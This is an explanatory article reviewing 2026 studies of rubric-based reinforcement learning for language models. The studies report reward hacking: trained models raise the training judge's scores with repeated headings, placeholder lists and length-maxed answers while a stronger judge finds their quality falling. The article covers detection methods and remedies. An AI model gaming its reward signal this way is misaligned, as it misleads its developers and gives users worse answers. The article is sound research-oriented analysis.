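The researchers then retrained the model with the same criteria but combined them differently.

| How the reward worked | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Added up the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Added them up, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
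| Added them up, with more weight on critical ones | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Grouped them, and every criterion in a group had to hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Gave one overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewrote the groups and added conditions for failure | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and different weights hardly helped, but every method that stopped counting criteria one by one helped. The best methods recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness.

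The researchers suggest that the rest of the loss comes from adding up the group scores, but their own results count against this. A version that gave a single yes or no for the entire rubric, with no scores to add up, reached only 36.9. Something else must explain most of the remaining 17 points, and missing criteria are a likely candidate. Fine-tuning the model on high-scoring example answers, without reinforcement learning, gave an appropriateness score of 66.3, higher than the untrained model's, but the fine-tuned model did worse on the medical and science exam questions.

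### Two curves that should move together

A developer needs to notice when scores stop tracking quality during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, every 20 training steps, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had two judges grade the same answers to questions outside the training data. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the other was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much to run.

It isn't enough to find that the training judge gives higher scores, because it may simply be more lenient. Suppose each judge has a constant bias:

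training judge's score = quality + b

stronger judge's score = quality + c

If b and c stay the same, any change in quality moves both scores by the same amount. One curve may be far above the other, but if they move in opposite directions, at least one judge's bias has changed as the answers changed.

As Qwen3-8B trained on medical prompts, its scores from the training judge and the stronger judge both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

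The test doesn't show which judge changed, so the stronger one could have become unfairly harsh on the new style of answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and examined the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. This makes a real decline in quality much more likely.

Because both judges use a rubric, the test can miss what the rubric omits. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the stronger training judge, scores from that judge and the panel rose together, yet the panel preferred the untrained medical model's answers to the trained model's when it judged without the rubric. Developers therefore also need to track, over the course of training, judgments from people or models that don't use the training rubric.

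Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely the same model would be to write those answers without it. This difference shrinks as training teaches the model to write such answers without the rubric. When it stops shrinking, further training is probably no longer helping. The signal closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), but it too depends on the rubric being right.

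In their check of this method, showing the untrained model the medical rubric raised its panel score from 0.25 to 0.75. Training with the weak judge and without the rubric in view never raised that score above 0.38. The charity's developer did much the same as showing the model the rubric when she put two of her criteria into her assistant's prompt.

### Comparing the remedies

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns points only some of the time. They still score all the answers to a prompt on the same criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair. The evaluation at the end of training uses the full rubric.

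In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts and found that the total rubric score rose while scores on criteria about conciseness fell. To address this, they group the criteria into broad dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style, and compare answers within each one. Every dimension has equal influence, so one with many criteria can't outweigh one with few.

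In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repair the rubric before training starts. One model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion, a second confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch the fault. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric gives full marks to an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia.

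The table shows late-training averages for the first two remedies and scores after training for the others. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the studies used different tests and judges.

| Remedy | Model and test | Untrained | Ordinary rubric training | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore half the criteria | Qwen3-8B, HealthBench-Hard | – | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Ignore half the criteria | Qwen3-8B, ResearchQA | – | 50.4 | 57.4 |
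| Balance the dimensions | Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 61.8 | 67.4 | 72.5 |
| Balance the dimensions | Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 36.4 | 40.7 | 49.7 |
| Group the criteria | Qwen3-4B, appropriateness | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Repair the rubric | Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 73.1 | 73.0 | 76.2 |

Ignoring criteria at random slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about ten points more than the average late in training with the remedy. Stopping there requires the developer to track the stronger judge's score, and picking the best of many checkpoints slightly inflates that score by chance.

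The gains are also uncertain because most configurations had only one training run. For the four-billion-parameter medical model, ignoring half the criteria raised the late average from 23.2 under ordinary training to 26.2, but a repeat run scored only 23.1. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than ordinary training.

Xia and colleagues found that their method produced larger gains than random dropping in chat and science but similar gains in medicine, where the dimensions were already fairly balanced. Their nine-point gain on GPQA-Diamond is useful evidence because the test has an answer key, but the test has only 198 questions and its results vary a lot between runs. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the difference between two training methods on this test was −3.5, −5.6 and +6.6 points in three repeat runs.

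Balancing can't restore a quality missing from the rubric, so Xia and colleagues added a reward from a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. This raised the late Arena-Hard average to 79.6, although the preference reward alone reached 77.1. Arena-Hard also tests which answers a judge prefers, so the result may overstate the benefit of this approach.

Repairing the rubric addresses missing criteria most directly. *Rubric Armor* also found that repair raised how often rubrics scored the better of two answers higher, from 70.1% to 77.1%, with hardly any increase in the number of criteria. The figure was only 71.7% when a model was asked to imagine possible faults without writing the bad answer. The charity's developer can use this method without training anything, by trying to write a useless answer that scores 10 out of 10.

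### Who decided that the answers got worse

Most of the "true quality" scores in these studies also come from AI judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel of AI judges with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each domain. On a measure that weights passes and failures equally, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. The stronger training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1 in the two domains, so the panel was not clearly better than the judge it was used to check. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The experts had labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, not the long answers that training produced.

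*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with physicians on nearly 30,000 pairs of answers and criteria. The model's agreement with a physician averaged 0.62, almost as high as the 0.65 between physicians. This supports using the model to apply the physicians' criteria, though it did worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45, compared with 0.57).

In the same study, AI judges were much less dependable without a rubric, and a verdict on "overall quality" could depend heavily on which model gave it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared science answers from the trained and untrained models. Where each had a clear preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model 1.2% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 90.3% of the time. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model.

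Doctors could settle the medical question with a fairly small blinded comparison. If they read 100 pairs of answers and preferred the untrained model's answer in 78 of them, the 95% interval would run from about 70% to 86%. The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, so the same comparison would also be worth making for the much larger models that people consult.
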